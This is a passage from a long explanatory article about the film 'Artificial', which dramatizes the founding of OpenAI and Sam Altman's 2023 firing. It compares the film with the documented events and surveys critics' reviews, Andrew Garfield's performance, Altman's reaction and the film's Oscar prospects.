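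He had also helped to change OpenAI's founding principles. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, he wrote to Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. When OpenAI added its for-profit company in March 2019, the announcement listed Sutskever and Brockman as authors.

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Critics can reasonably ask whether he meant it, or whether he stopped believing it once he had a company to run. Still, the two men had much the same plan in 2015, and each was torn between caution and speed long before they fell out. They thought that someone would build a dangerous technology, that it had better be them, and that this would cost a great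 deal of money.

The finished film apparently shows some of this on Sutskever's side. ScreenAnarchy writes that nobody at Google shares his ideas about how fast AI should develop, which leaves him open to Altman's charm. So he starts out impatient, a trait The A.V. Club also emphasizes. Gohil admires how Borisov plays a man who grows afraid of his life's work. That arc is close to the truth, even if the filmmakers have simplified it by giving some of his fervor to Altman.

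The story's main weakness is that it suggests the directors fired Altman to stop him from releasing something. Viewers will naturally assume this after the film builds for two hours towards a scientist confronting a businessman over dangerous technology. Il Giornale drew a similar conclusion, writing that the crisis came from a disagreement over the ethics of the technology. The best-supported reason for the board's vote is that the directors distrusted Altman, and safety came into it chiefly because they could not rely on what he told them about it.

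The film also includes the better-supported reason. According to Wales, other characters accuse Altman of lying, manipulating people and stirring up division to keep his job. This is very close to the first page of Sutskever's memo, although Rich finished his early drafts before the memo's contents were public. Strange also found that the final trailer is about honesty as well as safety. But if Altman lies on screen because he wants profits and safety is in the way, his dishonesty is only a result of that conflict, whereas for the real directors it was the main problem.

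Telling the story through Sutskever has clear advantages. He was present at nearly every important stage, from Hinton's laboratory to the vote, so newcomers can learn where the technology came from without a lecture. His change of heart also shows why some people who built these systems fear them, which would be harder to understand from Altman's side. And he had the most to lose by acting. He risked his laboratory, his friendships and shares worth billions of dollars, while Toner and McCauley risked unpaid or minor positions.

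But Sutskever's point of view makes it easy to overlook how the firing was possible and why it failed. Because a charity controlled the business, three directors with no shares in OpenAI needed only one founder's vote to fire Altman, and Sutskever's conscience may explain why he gave them his. They lost because Microsoft had offered jobs to the staff, who also had money at stake. If the audience sees a good man lose to a bad one, the lesson is that OpenAI needed better leaders. The real events raised the harder question of whether any board could control a company whose employees and investors wanted something else.

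According to The A.V. Club, Belloni described the Sutskever of the draft as "leveraged, marginalized, and ultimately betrayed" by Altman. He compared him to Eduardo Saverin, the co-founder played by Garfield whom Mark Zuckerberg forces out in *The Social Network*. The comparison only partly works. Sutskever did lose influence at OpenAI, but he had moved against Altman first. He also kept his shares, whereas Saverin went to court because Facebook had diluted his.

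### Albergotti's objection and the filmmakers' defense

The first trailer, released on 8 September, made some people suspect that the film would simplify Altman. *Amazon Buried the ChatGPT Movie Months After Its $50 Billion Deal* (Strange, 2026) describes the trailer's opening, in which Altman walks into his compound, passes through a security gate and opens his laptop in a dim room lined with assault weapons.

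The film's arsenal exaggerates something Altman said. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to, in case of a disaster such as a deadly virus or an attack by AI. He may have kept only a few guns, and showing a wall of them makes him look militant rather than nervous.

Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, objected the next day in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama* that the film was like a James Bond film without Bond and "inherently less interesting than reality". OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, on the day the trailer came out. Albergotti thought the coincidence showed how the company keeps achieving remarkable things while its reputation suffers. If Altman were simply a villain, that could explain the bad reputation, but it would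 be harder to explain why so many gifted people work for him and produce such results.

A trailer is poor evidence about a 140-minute film, because distributors choose the most menacing shots to sell tickets. Still, some critics who saw the whole film confirmed his guess. The A.V. Club, which liked it, also calls Altman a Bond villain. ScreenAnarchy complains that everything is "more morally and ethically black-and-white" than in life and that supposedly intelligent characters act stupid so that nobody can miss the message. Gohil instead found the film's Altman charming, hard to read, and more difficult to judge as the film goes on.

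Albergotti is right that the real events offer better material than an armory. Murati helped to remove a man she distrusted and then helped to restore him, and Sutskever demanded that his own board resign. A film could dramatize these reversals without a villain. Still, Albergotti's argument is strongest against the trailer, since a film can have a villain and also show why people follow him. Gohil's and Wales's descriptions of a friendly, persuasive Altman suggest that Guadagnino tried to do both.

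The filmmakers have made strong claims about the film's accuracy. In a note at the top of the draft, Rich called the script "the most accurate portrayal of what has happened to our world and why". Guadagnino told il Giornale that the production hired a team of lawyers to check every line so that it would not be sued by companies worth billions. He said the filmmakers had to be rigorous, "resisted the temptation of fiction" and did not want to moralize.

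Rich's account of why he wrote the script makes that last claim hard to accept. A friend who had worked in the field since 2008 told him things he at first found hard to believe. He tried to raise the alarm in articles for Time and The New Yorker and on podcasts, and when that did not work, he turned to an emotional story. The warning came before the plot, which does not make it wrong but helps to explain why Sutskever, who could deliver it with the most authority, became the hero. According to Esquire Singapore, Belloni told a podcast audience that he had read the script, and summed up its message as being that these men "could potentially end the world".

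Legal checks constrain the film, though more narrowly than Guadagnino implies. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the filmmakers knew a damaging claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The film opens in the United Kingdom in January, and English law is stricter. The filmmakers would generally have to prove there that the claim was substantially true. Lawyers would therefore closely examine any scene in which Altman tells a specific lie to a specific person. They would have less reason to worry about an obvious joke, a missing co-founder or a chant led by the wrong man.

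The changes that critics describe are normal in films about real people, and few of them would mislead anyone about what happened in November 2023. But Guadagnino's claim to have resisted fiction is too strong. Stern (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation* that Altman has publicly named one detail he says the film got wrong. A comparison with the documents already turns up several more, some of which flatter Sutskever at Altman's expense.

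## The New York and London premieres and the reviews

### The two screenings

The New York Film Festival used to host few world premieres. Cheshire writes that this changed in 2025, when the distributor A24 premiered Josh Safdie's *Marty Supreme* there at a surprise screening. The film grossed nearly $200 million worldwide and was nominated for the Oscar for best picture. Other distributors reportedly noticed, and the festival hosted seven world premieres in 2026. Neon followed a similar plan with *Artificial*, which played on Monday, 5 October, and opens on Christmas Day.

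Dennis Lim, the festival's head of programming, introduced the film by telling the audience, "We need to understand how we got here," mxdwn Movies reported. Garfield attended the screening. Rich answered questions afterward and mentioned the friend whose warnings had first made him worry about AI.

About a month before the premiere, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, gave a similar warning. He said that AI's own developers sincerely fear it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Cheshire thought the statement made the premiere "eerily timely" and might make *Artificial* the most important drama of 2026. He left the screening "shaken and dazed" and wished the film could open the next day.

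The London Film Festival added *Artificial* after announcing its main program. The film was given a Gala screening at the Royal Festival Hall at 9 pm on Sunday, 11 October, with repeat screenings on the 15th and 16th. It was Guadagnino's third consecutive year at the festival, after *Queer* in 2024 and *After the Hunt* in 2025. In its program note, the BFI promised "human drama and ethical conundrums", but in a review on his own website, Mann (2026) recalls a London audience laughing every time Ike Barinholtz's Musk entered a room.

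### Scores, first reactions and grades

Whether *Artificial* premiered to acclaim depends on which responses one counts. Stern (2026) reported in *'Artificial' Reviews Are In*, a roundup for the celebrity news site Just Jared, that the film had a Rotten Tomatoes score of 92 percent from 13 reviews on 7 October. Rotten Tomatoes' *Artificial (2026)* page had shown the same percentage from 12 reviews a day earlier. Each score reflects a single negative review, and one more would have lowered the 7 October score to 86 percent. Both scores also predate every London review and some of the harsher New York ones.

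A Rotten Tomatoes score is the percentage of reviews that are positive, so a mildly positive review counts as much as a rave. The site usually treats three stars out of five as positive, so The Guardian's three-star review probably raised the score, even though it called *Artificial* "muddled".

Several of the most flattering quotations come from first reactions, which critics write within hours of a screening, often in a sentence or two. Clayton Davis of Variety called *Artificial* Guadagnino's "best film in a decade", which ranks it above *Call Me by Your Name*. On X, Joshua Rothkopf of the Los Angeles Times called it "the spiritual sequel to *The Social Network*", the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook. Matt Neglia of the awards site Next Best Picture, also on X, wrote that it "might be the most urgently relevant film of our time". Stern quotes all three alongside full reviews, although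 a short post leaves little room for reservations. Davis and Neglia also cover the Oscar race, so they may have been judging the film partly as a contender.

Grades from full reviews were less favorable. The highest came from Bautista (2026), in *Reviews*, written for the website of the podcast Contra Zoom Pod. The table converts letter grades to the 100-point scale used by Metacritic, a site that averages critics' grades.

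| Critic or outlet | Grade | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bautista | 5 stars out of 5 | 100 |
| Financial Times | 4 stars out of 5 | 80 |
| Mann | 4 stars out of 5 | 80 |
| The A.V. Club | B | 75 |
| Consequence | B | 75 |
| The Guardian | 3 stars out of 5 | 60 |

These six grades average 78, and the four from established publications average between 72 and 73. Those averages are good for a difficult film, but well below what one would expect from Davis's remark. The sample is also small and leaves out critics who gave no grade, including some of the film's warmest admirers and its most thorough detractor.

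The London reviews were also favorable, but more qualified. Wales, whom *After the Hunt* had disappointed, wrote that *Artificial* restored her faith in Guadagnino, though she had doubts about its accuracy and its thin supporting characters. Mann gave the film four stars but concluded that it "didn't quite nail it". The Guardian and the Financial Times had both published their verdicts by 6 October, five days before London saw the film, so the difference between the two festivals' reviews is not evidence of a difference between American and British taste.

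Opinion has stayed mixed. Duffy (2026), in a *Film Review* headline on 21 November, called *Artificial* an Oscar contender that "packs a wallop" but leaves "a sour taste". It is fair to say that the film premiered to acclaim in New York, but its reviews since then are better described as mostly positive.

### Praise for the subject and praise for the film

Much of the praise was for the film's timeliness. The Hollywood Reporter called it the "movie of the moment", and Nicolas Rapold of the Financial Times cited "the urgency of that story" as one reason to see it. TheWrap's critic called it a "sensual, terrifying audit of our present and future apocalypse" and hoped it could be more than a reminder of what people might lose.

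Olga Artemyeva of ScreenAnarchy thought *Artificial* was almost certain to do well with critics because its target is something that "pretty much everyone agrees can easily destroy humanity". She argued that it has many of the same faults as *After the Hunt*, Guadagnino's drama about an accusation of sexual assault, which had divided people over its subject. She thought critics would forgive those faults in *Artificial* because they share its anger.

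Her suspicion is reasonable for the shortest reactions, which mention little besides the film's relevance, but it does not explain the longer favorable reviews. Cheshire calls *Artificial* "filmmaking of a very high order" and arguably Guadagnino's best work, and he gives reasons unrelated to whether AI is dangerous, including the film's atmosphere and momentum. He also denies that it indicts the people building AI or predicts either utopia or disaster. Zacharek's TIME review, *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future* (2026), describes the film as exhilarating as well as despairing. The headline's emphasis on entertainment suggests that Zacharek valued more than the film's message.

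The most serious complaint is that the characters are thin. Artemyeva writes that the film blames the danger of AI on the moral failures of the people who make it, yet shows "so very few genuine human interactions". She thinks Sutskever suffers most, because Borisov has only one trait to play, a fixation on the task in front of him, and the second half reduces the character to an abstract idealist. Screen International's critic similarly calls the film "surprisingly toothless" and says the screenplay fails to "offer any real insight" into the makers of the technology.

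Critics who liked the film often single out Borisov. Cheshire considers his performance the most realistic in the film. Monica Castillo of The A.V. Club finds that he keeps a kind of innocence throughout, with an underlying impatience that explains the character's poor manners and lack of business sense. Artemyeva describes much the same behavior but sees it as a device for moving the plot along, where Castillo sees a person.

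Some reviewers found the second half weaker. Mann loved the first half, especially Rylance's early scenes with Borisov, but called the film "a game of two halves". Artemyeva's complaint about Sutskever also grows stronger as the film goes on. According to World of Reel, the test version of April 2026 centred on Sutskever in its first half, then gradually shifted to Altman. If the finished film kept that structure, the second half may suffer simply because it moves away from the character the film has spent an hour building.

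### Comedy and dread

The Guardian's critic found parts of *Artificial* "genuinely chilling" but called the film as a whole a "tonal jumble". Others thought the mixture of tones was intentional. Magidson (2026), in *NYFF Film Review*, published within hours of the premiere, used both "funny" and "terrifying" in the headline, and Gohil used "darkly comic" in hers.

Adams argues most fully that the film's comedy and the fear it provokes belong together. He thinks Guadagnino has made the story look like a 2000s teen comedy, with hoodies and cargo shorts, and says it could almost be *Superbad*. The characters giggle, throw parties and cannot talk to women, yet they are in charge of a technology that may transform the world. On this reading, their immaturity is both funny and frightening, and a more solemn film would flatter them by treating them as grown-ups.

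Yorke calls the film "straight-faced horror", but she seems to be judging where it ends up rather than denying that it is funny, since she also finds Barinholtz "hysterical".

The critics disagree mostly about the portrayal of Musk. Mann thinks Barinholtz has him "to a 'T'". Cheshire, who otherwise praises the film, finds this Musk so broad that he "almost doesn't work", and Artemyeva says the writing of Musk becomes a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, the form in which Rich made his name. Cheshire places the performances on a semicircle, with Borisov's realism at one end, Barinholtz's cartoonishness at the other, and Garfield between them, borrowing from both.

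A joke can get a laugh and still spoil the scene around it, so the audience's laughter doesn't settle who is right. A cartoonish Musk would do limited harm if he appears only occasionally, but he would do more if viewers stopped believing that he could have helped to found OpenAI, since the plot depends on Sutskever taking his offer seriously. Adams's defense also fits the young staff better than it fits Musk, who was in his forties and already ran two large businesses when the real company began.

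### The people and the machines

Almost all critics agree that *Artificial* is more about people than about AI. Castillo says the science "plays second fiddle to the human drama". Yorke approves of this focus and compares the film to *The Social Network*, which she thinks has little to do with Facebook. Gohil says ambition, fear and the desire for control make the film compelling.

Cheshire justifies the film's focus on boardroom maneuvers by arguing that personality, ego and conflicting aims shape how AI reaches the public and what it may do there. That is a good reason to make a film about a boardroom, but it also makes Artemyeva's objection more damaging if she is right, because a film that explains AI through its makers depends on those characters being convincing.

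Critics disagreed about how well the film explains the people it portrays. *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (Ryan, 2026) credits it with "a great job" of showing who they are, what drives them and how everyone else ended up here. The Hollywood Reporter called the film a "primer" on how OpenAI came to be. Screen International's critic found no insight into the people involved.

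These critics may be asking for different things, since a film can explain clearly what its characters did, and in what order, without explaining why. Mann's favorite example is of the first kind of explanation. In a meeting at Google in November 2014, Sutskever suggests that AGI might arrive within 30 or 40 years, and Hinton dismisses the idea as "dangerous nonsense" and says it is at least a century away. The scene quickly shows how improbable the present once looked to experts, and Mann was struck that it was set only 12 years ago. But he assumed the script reflected history, and the real Hinton was speaking of decades at around that time, so the scene's quick explanation can also mislead viewers.

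Giving the machines less attention can also weaken the film's menace, which depends on the idea that AI could do terrible things. If viewers see little of what the systems can do, they must take the characters' word for the danger. Audiences in late 2026 may be willing to, given what they already hear about AI. Rothkopf, at least, came away thinking about the technology, writing that *Artificial* arrives at "a vision as scary as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*", a 1970 film in which a defense computer takes control of the world.

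### Camera, editing and music

Some viewers found Guadagnino's previous two films hard to get through. Mann was relieved to find *Artificial* "surprisingly spritely" and thought it was Guadagnino's most accessible film. The film is rated PG-13 in the United States for some strong language, so teenagers can see it without an adult.

The film is still visually busy. Castillo describes people moving at different speeds within the picture and abrupt cuts that speed up the later events, and compares the editing with that of *Challengers* and *Queer*. She also notes that the Californian sun keeps streaming into the frame, making some characters, mostly Altman, squint or shield their eyes. She thinks Guadagnino and his cinematographer, Malik Hassan Sayeed, are trying to throw light on backroom deals. The squinting is also a simple visual joke, since Altman is supposed to be the one with the vision.

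Castillo also mentions a close shot of Garfield's hand as Altman embraces Sutskever and draws him into the group. Adams was struck by how physical the film is for one about such cerebral people. He lists men grabbing each other by the neck, the sound of someone slurping green juice, and slow-motion parties in white underpants. He says the little sex in the film "always feels like snuggling". He thinks Guadagnino uses all this to find something human, and rather sad, in characters who would prefer to be machines.

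Artemyeva found the style a burden. She writes that the direction "doesn't really support the narrative but rather overwhelms it", as she thought it had in *After the Hunt*. Mann had a smaller complaint about one scene, in which the staff celebrate a breakthrough with beer in slow motion. He calls the sequence "a terrific bit of cinema" but would have kept it as a single shot, because he felt that cutting between angles weakened it.

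The music has caused less argument. Castillo thought Albarn's score sounded like "a funeral dirge", in the manner of a milder Nick Cave. She felt this suited the story because it makes the characters seem to be sitting on a bomb that could go off at any moment. The score may also help with the problem of tone, because slow, mournful music under scenes of young men behaving foolishly reminds the audience that the story will end badly.

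### *The Social Network* or *The Wolf of Wall Street*?

Test audiences compared *Artificial* with *The Social Network* in April, long before the premiere. Esquire Singapore's *The Artificial Teaser Is Like The Social Network Meets Ex Machina* (2026) made the same comparison in September, based on just over a minute of footage. In the week of 7 October, when *The Social Reckoning*, the official follow-up to the 2010 film, received its first reactions, LaBee (2026) reported in *The Social Reckoning Reactions Dropped* that people online were calling *Artificial* the true successor instead.

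The likeness to *The Social Network* starts with the casting of Garfield, who played Mark Zuckerberg's betrayed partner, Eduardo Saverin, in that film. Bautista adds that its director, David Fincher, first considered Garfield for Zuckerberg but thought his "emotional access to his core humanity" made him wrong for the part. Sixteen years later, Garfield plays the founder in *Artificial*, and Borisov plays the trusting partner.

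*Artificial* and *The Social Network* both turn the history of a technology company into the story of a broken friendship and leave the product mostly in the background. Both are also about how a few young men came to affect the lives of billions of people. Artemyeva thinks Guadagnino and Rich were deliberately trying to match *The Social Network*, which went beyond facts anyone could look up and showed how an invention changes the world around it. She does not think they succeed. Consequence's critic wrote that *Artificial* does not surpass other true stories about Silicon Valley and is "not steeped in subtlety".

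Fincher's film cuts between events at Harvard and testimony in two lawsuits, so viewers hear conflicting versions and have to decide whom to believe, while *Artificial* runs more or less in order. The dispute over Altman's firing would have suited Fincher's method well, but most of the testimony did not exist when Rich wrote his script. Telling the story in sequence makes it easier for newcomers to follow, but it also makes it harder to leave them in doubt about Altman, which may explain some of the complaints about black-and-white morality.

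Guadagnino also avoided the most obvious similarity to *The Social Network* by choosing Albarn to write the music. Trent Reznor and Atticus Ross, who won an Oscar for scoring the earlier film, wrote the music for Guadagnino's previous four features.

Ryan expected everyone to compare the film with *The Social Network* and thought the comparison misleading. He felt that Fincher almost revered his Zuckerberg, who was not a good person but was recognizably human, driven by the belief that others looked down on him. Ryan found no such sympathy in *Artificial*. He also argued that the technologies differ, because Facebook let people connect, whereas AI may make them obsolete. *Artificial* reminded him more of *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Martin Scorsese's 2013 film about the crooked stockbroker Jordan Belfort. Ryan called Belfort a "dirtbag party boy" who could ruin only his clients, and saw Altman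 as the same type of man in charge of humanity's future.

He has a personal reason to be angry, since he writes that he is fairly certain OpenAI is why he no longer has a full-time job. Still, other critics' descriptions support the parallel. The chanting, drinking and slow-motion parties suit a story about a salesman whose staff adore him, and have little in common with Fincher's lonely Zuckerberg. Adams doesn't mention Scorsese, but describes the film's OpenAI as a cult with one person at its center.

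The parallel has limits. Belfort narrates *The Wolf of Wall Street*, so viewers share his pleasure for three hours, whereas *Artificial* mostly follows Sutskever, who comes to regret what he helped build. *Artificial* is also much tamer, as its rating suggests. Nobody has charged Altman with a crime, whereas Belfort went to prison for fraud.

The most useful part of Ryan's comparison is his doubt about Scorsese's film. Critics argued in 2013 over whether it glamorized Belfort, and many said he was obviously a loser. Ryan was never convinced, because the characters spend most of the film dancing on yachts, the real Belfort has a small part in it, and Leonardo DiCaprio recorded an advertisement for him. He now thinks the stronger message may be that such people get away with it. *Artificial* almost inevitably raises the same question, because its Altman is charming and funny, he wins, and the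 real Altman still runs OpenAI.

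## Andrew Garfield's performance, Altman's response and the Oscar race

The charm of the film's Altman depends on Garfield, who had about two weeks between officially joining the cast and the start of filming. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield and Sam Altman can't agree on whether they've met* reports that the filmmakers cast the film quickly and shot it in roughly two months to keep up with events at OpenAI. Garfield already knew Guadagnino from *After the Hunt*, in which he played a professor accused of sexual assault.

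### How Garfield prepared

The Film-News article *Artificial star Andrew Garfield tells what he really thinks about Sam Altman* credits Garfield with "months of intense research" into the influence and charm of technology leaders. Filming ran from July to October 2025, so he must have started the research before his casting was official or continued it during the shoot.

Garfield did not consult Altman. In an Esquire profile quoted in deeptonews' *Andrew Garfield Gets Candid on Playing Sam Altman*, he said he had worked from "the script and court transcripts and interviews and research".

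It is unclear which court transcripts Garfield meant. Altman testified at Musk's trial in May 2026, seven months after filming ended, and the court had unsealed parts of his deposition only that January. So Garfield probably had not read Altman's answer to the question "Are you completely trustworthy?" when he played him. He may have meant earlier court records or been speaking loosely.

Years of public interviews would have shown Garfield how Altman stands, talks and handles a question when he knows people are watching. But the board's complaints were about what Altman told colleagues in private, and for that Garfield had to rely mainly on Rich's script.

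### What Garfield has said about Altman

Garfield has spoken cautiously about Altman but bluntly about AI. "I don't know this person, to be clear," he told Esquire, before discussing the kind of person who takes responsibility for a technology that would do "a hell of a lot of damage to the soul of humanity". The printed quote describes a technology "that you know is going to do" this damage. If "you know" is only a verbal habit, he was giving his opinion of AI. If he meant it literally, he was accusing the people in charge of knowingly doing harm.

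Garfield was more specific about Altman's character in an interview with the website BroBible. The headline of Italiano (2026), *Andrew Garfield On Playing Sam Altman*, quotes him describing a "modern emperor" who feels that he is the right leader for this moment. Garfield had made *Artificial* back to back with *The Uprising*, a film about the English peasants' revolt of 1381, so he may already have been thinking about rulers. An emperor of this kind is vain but sincerely believes that things will go better if he is in charge. That motive is more interesting than greed, and it would be harder to talk him out of it.

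Garfield was glad to leave the part behind. *Andrew Garfield Admits He Didn't Love Playing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (DeFrank, 2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "Thank God that's over" and describes his relief at letting go of heavy characters.

Garfield does not mind being associated with Altman. Jesse Eisenberg, who played Mark Zuckerberg in *The Social Network*, has been uneasy about his association with Zuckerberg. Garfield said he was "not concerned about that" and didn't think Eisenberg should be either, according to The A.V. Club's *Unlike Jesse Eisenberg, Andrew Garfield isn't worried about being associated*.

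### The performance

Altman told Vanity Fair that Garfield had "nailed" his "quirky mannerisms", and said, "He did walk like me." Altman was judging from a trailer and his memory of a brief encounter that Garfield says never took place.

Critics have written more about how the film's Altman treats people. In her review for The A.V. Club, Castillo calls him an "enthusiastic hiker and hypeman" and a "social gadfly" who is gifted at the kinds of communication that matter in Silicon Valley. He wins people over by paying attention to them. When Sutskever feels underappreciated at Google, Altman is enthusiastic about his work and puts an arm around him.

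Bautista, who gave the film five stars, begins his review with Garfield's looks and "undeniable" charisma. He also mentions a "natural soulfulness" that he thinks suited Garfield to play a Jesuit priest for Martin Scorsese. David Fincher thought a similar quality made Garfield wrong for Zuckerberg in 2010. It is more useful for this Altman, who has to persuade Sutskever, a brilliant and rather suspicious scientist, to leave a secure job. A colder actor could have played the ambition, but the audience might have wondered why Sutskever went with him.

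#### Garfield and Borisov

Castillo describes Altman and Sutskever as an entertaining odd couple. Altman is at ease with everyone, while Borisov's Sutskever is solemn, awkward and too earnest to lie even when the company's future depends on it. Borisov keeps his face still for much of the film, but Castillo thinks the performance has "much more depth" than this first suggests. Sutskever's impatience breaks through at inopportune moments, which makes him less predictable than Altman.

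The pairing is funny and also sets up the firing. Altman has been Sutskever's loudest supporter, so by turning on him, Sutskever loses the person who made him feel valued. Sutskever's decision would have been much easier if Altman had been a villain who bullied him from the start.

The two actors also work in different styles, and Cheshire finds Garfield's more cartoonish than Borisov's. The difference can help the story, because Altman is always performing while Borisov's character cannot perform at all. It can also make the actors seem to be in different films, which may be why Garfield divided the April test audience.

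Wales expects everybody to talk about Garfield, although she sees the film mainly as Sutskever's story. Garfield has the showier part, since Altman flatters and deceives people while Sutskever mostly watches and worries. If ScreenAnarchy's critic is right that the script gives Borisov only one trait to play, the imbalance comes more from Rich's writing than from either actor's performance.

#### Bond villain or something subtler?

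The subheading of Castillo's review calls Garfield's Altman "a manipulative Bond villain", but the review itself describes someone less grand, who hikes, talks up the company and coaxes people into things rather than threatening them. She does think that Guadagnino and Rich "do not take a kind view" of a man who bet everything on speed over safety. She objects to his recklessness and manipulation.

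Other critics use different insults. The summary of Yorke's review calls Garfield "diabolical", Adams's headline uses "tech-creep", and Ryan chose "dirtbag party boy". These suggest different characters, since a diabolical man knows what he is doing and a party boy may have no long-term plan. Having no plan could be just as frightening in someone who runs an AI company. The critics may each be responding to a different part of a long performance, or Garfield may have played the role ambiguously enough to allow all these readings.

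Gohil goes furthest in the other direction, finding Altman charming, hard to read, and more difficult to judge as the film goes on. Charm alone would not make the portrayal subtle, because a manipulator needs it too. The subtlety depends on whether viewers can tell if Altman believes what he says. Unlike a Bond villain, who knows he is lying, Garfield's "modern emperor" might sincerely think that OpenAI needs him and treat the truth as a minor detail.

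The second version would be closer to what is known. Murati and Sutskever have testified that Altman said false things to colleagues, and he has blamed misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board. Nobody has established what he was thinking, and a performance that leaves viewers unsure would be fairer than the script's harsher lines, both to Altman and to the people who worked with him for years before deciding they could not trust him.

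### Altman's response

Altman commented on the film in the first part of an interview with Vanity Fair. Stern reported his remarks on 5 October, the day of the world premiere, and AsiaOne's *Sam Altman found it 'really weird' seeing Andrew Garfield portray him* (2026) repeated some of them two days later. Altman had watched the trailer, but his comment that "maybe it will be good" implies that he had not seen the film.

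Altman said he did not expect an "accurate depiction", "except for the walk". He said the filmmakers were "trying to make a good movie" and that he didn't think they were "going for accuracy". This contradicts Rich and Guadagnino, who have both insisted that the film is accurate.

Altman singled out one scene as wrong, the trailer's room full of weapons. "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall," he said. He admitted to a "survivalist mindset" and said that his ranch could operate off-grid. He denied only the bunker and the display, for which there is no evidence, and this does not contradict what he told The New Yorker in 2016 about having guns.

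Altman's point about the armory was easy to win, because the film's case against him doesn't depend on it. The serious charge is that he lied to his colleagues, which he doesn't address in the remarks Stern quotes. He had seen only a short trailer, so his silence about the boardroom scenes means little. A response after he has seen the whole film would be more informative, especially if he identified a conversation that the filmmakers had invented.

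Altman also denied any role in Amazon's decision to drop the film. Asked whether he or anyone acting for him had spoken to Amazon about it, he answered, "I did not, and I don't know of anyone else who did." He said he had never discussed it with Jeff Bezos either. He was not under oath, and the second half of his answer covers only what he knows, but no sourced account of the withdrawal contradicts him. Even if his denial is true, someone at Amazon could still have acted to protect the OpenAI deal without being asked.

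#### His brother and the others portrayed

Altman's younger brother Jack, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, had responded to the trailer on X on 8 September, the day it came out. He began by joking that he would be delighted to see "a feature length film making fun of my brother". Ray (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Brother Shares Blunt Reaction to Andrew Garfield in ‘Artificial’ Trailer*, called the post as a whole blunt and Jack unimpressed.

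OpenAI has publicly backed Altman on one point, his story of meeting Garfield. The opinions of Musk, Sutskever, Murati, Hinton and the former directors on the film are less clear. Sutskever's would be the most useful, because he was present for most of the events and the film portrays him favorably. He would have no obvious motive except accuracy for correcting a scene that makes him look good. Toner and McCauley could say whether Rich has understood why they voted to fire Altman.

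### Did Altman and Garfield meet?

Altman and Garfield disagree about whether they saw each other while Guadagnino was filming outside Altman's house. Neither says that they spoke.

Altman told Vanity Fair that he had ignored the notices about filming on his street. One morning he walked out to get coffee and found cameras and "a guy dressed exactly like me", carrying the same backpack. He felt he was in "some weird glitch of the simulation", then realized what was happening. "We waved and went on," he said.

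Garfield responded almost immediately, at a question-and-answer session after the New York premiere. "If that happened, I must have blacked out," he said, adding that the crew had not seen Altman that day.

Garfield gave GQ a fuller account in November. He said he had replayed Altman's interview several times because it confused him. He remembered the day as "eerie" and thought he had seen one security guard. He also said the production had been told that Altman was not at home. *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Story About Meeting on 'Artificial' Set* (Welch, 2026) quotes his most direct denial, "I've never waved at Sam," and his suggestion that Altman "maybe mistook someone else for me". An OpenAI representative told GQ that Altman was at home and did wave at Garfield.

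Vanity Fair returned to the subject on 19 November. Garfield said he had been looking out for Altman all day, checking tinted car windows and the windows of the house. "No, I didn't see him," he said. "I wish I had." Monica Barbaro, who plays Murati, doubted that Altman had been there. "That feels textbook to me," she said, which The A.V. Club took as a reference to Altman's reputation for deception.

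Garfield's own suggestion would explain most of this. Film crews often use stand-ins, who take an actor's place while the crew sets up the lights and cameras, and sometimes doubles in full costume. Altman could have mistaken one of them for Garfield and waved. The mannerisms are harder to explain, since a stand-in has no reason to imitate anyone's walk. But Altman had seen Garfield walk in the trailer before the interview, and he may have added that to his memory of the encounter.

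It is also possible that Garfield missed him. Actors don't look at passers-by in the middle of a take, although Garfield says he was looking for him. The production's belief that the house was empty is weak evidence, because security guards might well tell a film crew that their employer is away even when he is home.

The other two statements add almost no evidence. OpenAI's representative presumably got the story from Altman, and Barbaro did not claim to have seen what happened. She assumes that Altman is dishonest and uses that to judge whether he was honest this time. Dated footage from the set, or from a security camera at the house, could show what happened.

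The wave is unimportant and shouldn't be treated as evidence about the firing, since people often misremember brief encounters. It has had so much coverage because the disagreement over it looks like the one in the film, in which Altman gives one account and the people around him give another. The coverage has also kept *Artificial* in the news during the weeks when distributors are trying to get voters to watch their films.

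### The Oscar race

Several film writers consider *Artificial* an Oscar contender. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences is due to announce its nominations on 21 January 2027, and the ceremony is on 14 March.

#### The Gotham Awards

The Gotham Awards, the first big ceremony of the season, took place in New York on 30 November. They favor independent and international films. Cinemagia's *Gotham Awards 2026/2027* (2026) does not list *Artificial* among the winners. Olivia Wilde's *The Invite* won best feature. John Malkovich, for *Wild Horse Nine*, and Julianne Moore, for *The Debut*, shared the gender-neutral prize for lead performance, which had ten nominees. Another Neon film, *Clarissa*, won for its adapted screenplay.

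This result is not much of a setback. *'The Invite' and John Malkovich win at Gotham Awards* (Coyle, 2026) reports that the ceremony comes so early that many late-year releases are not eligible, and a film opening on Christmas Day may have been one of them. Distributors also choose which films to enter, and Universal did not enter Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey*. *Gotham Awards 2026 Nominations* (Lee, 2026) reported in October that the nominations were widely spread, with five films tied for the lead at four each.

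Even winning the Gotham for best feature gives a film no great advantage at the Oscars. Only seven films in 22 years have won both that award and the Oscar for best picture, according to *Gotham Awards* (Pond, 2026).

Later awards will be more informative because they also cover the Christmas releases. The National Board of Review and the main critics' groups usually vote in December, and the Golden Globes usually announce nominations in the second week of that month. The Globes have separate categories for dramas and for musicals or comedies, which could matter for *Artificial* because critics have called it everything from a scathing comedy to straight-faced horror.

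#### Forecasts and votes

The case for the film's Oscar chances still rests on opinions. Duffy put "Oscar contender" in the headline of a review in November, and two critics who cover the awards race, Clayton Davis of Variety and Matt Neglia of Next Best Picture, praised the film extravagantly after the premiere. Opinion has clearly improved since June, when Ruimy reasoned that Amazon would have kept the film if it had seen any chance of an Oscar.

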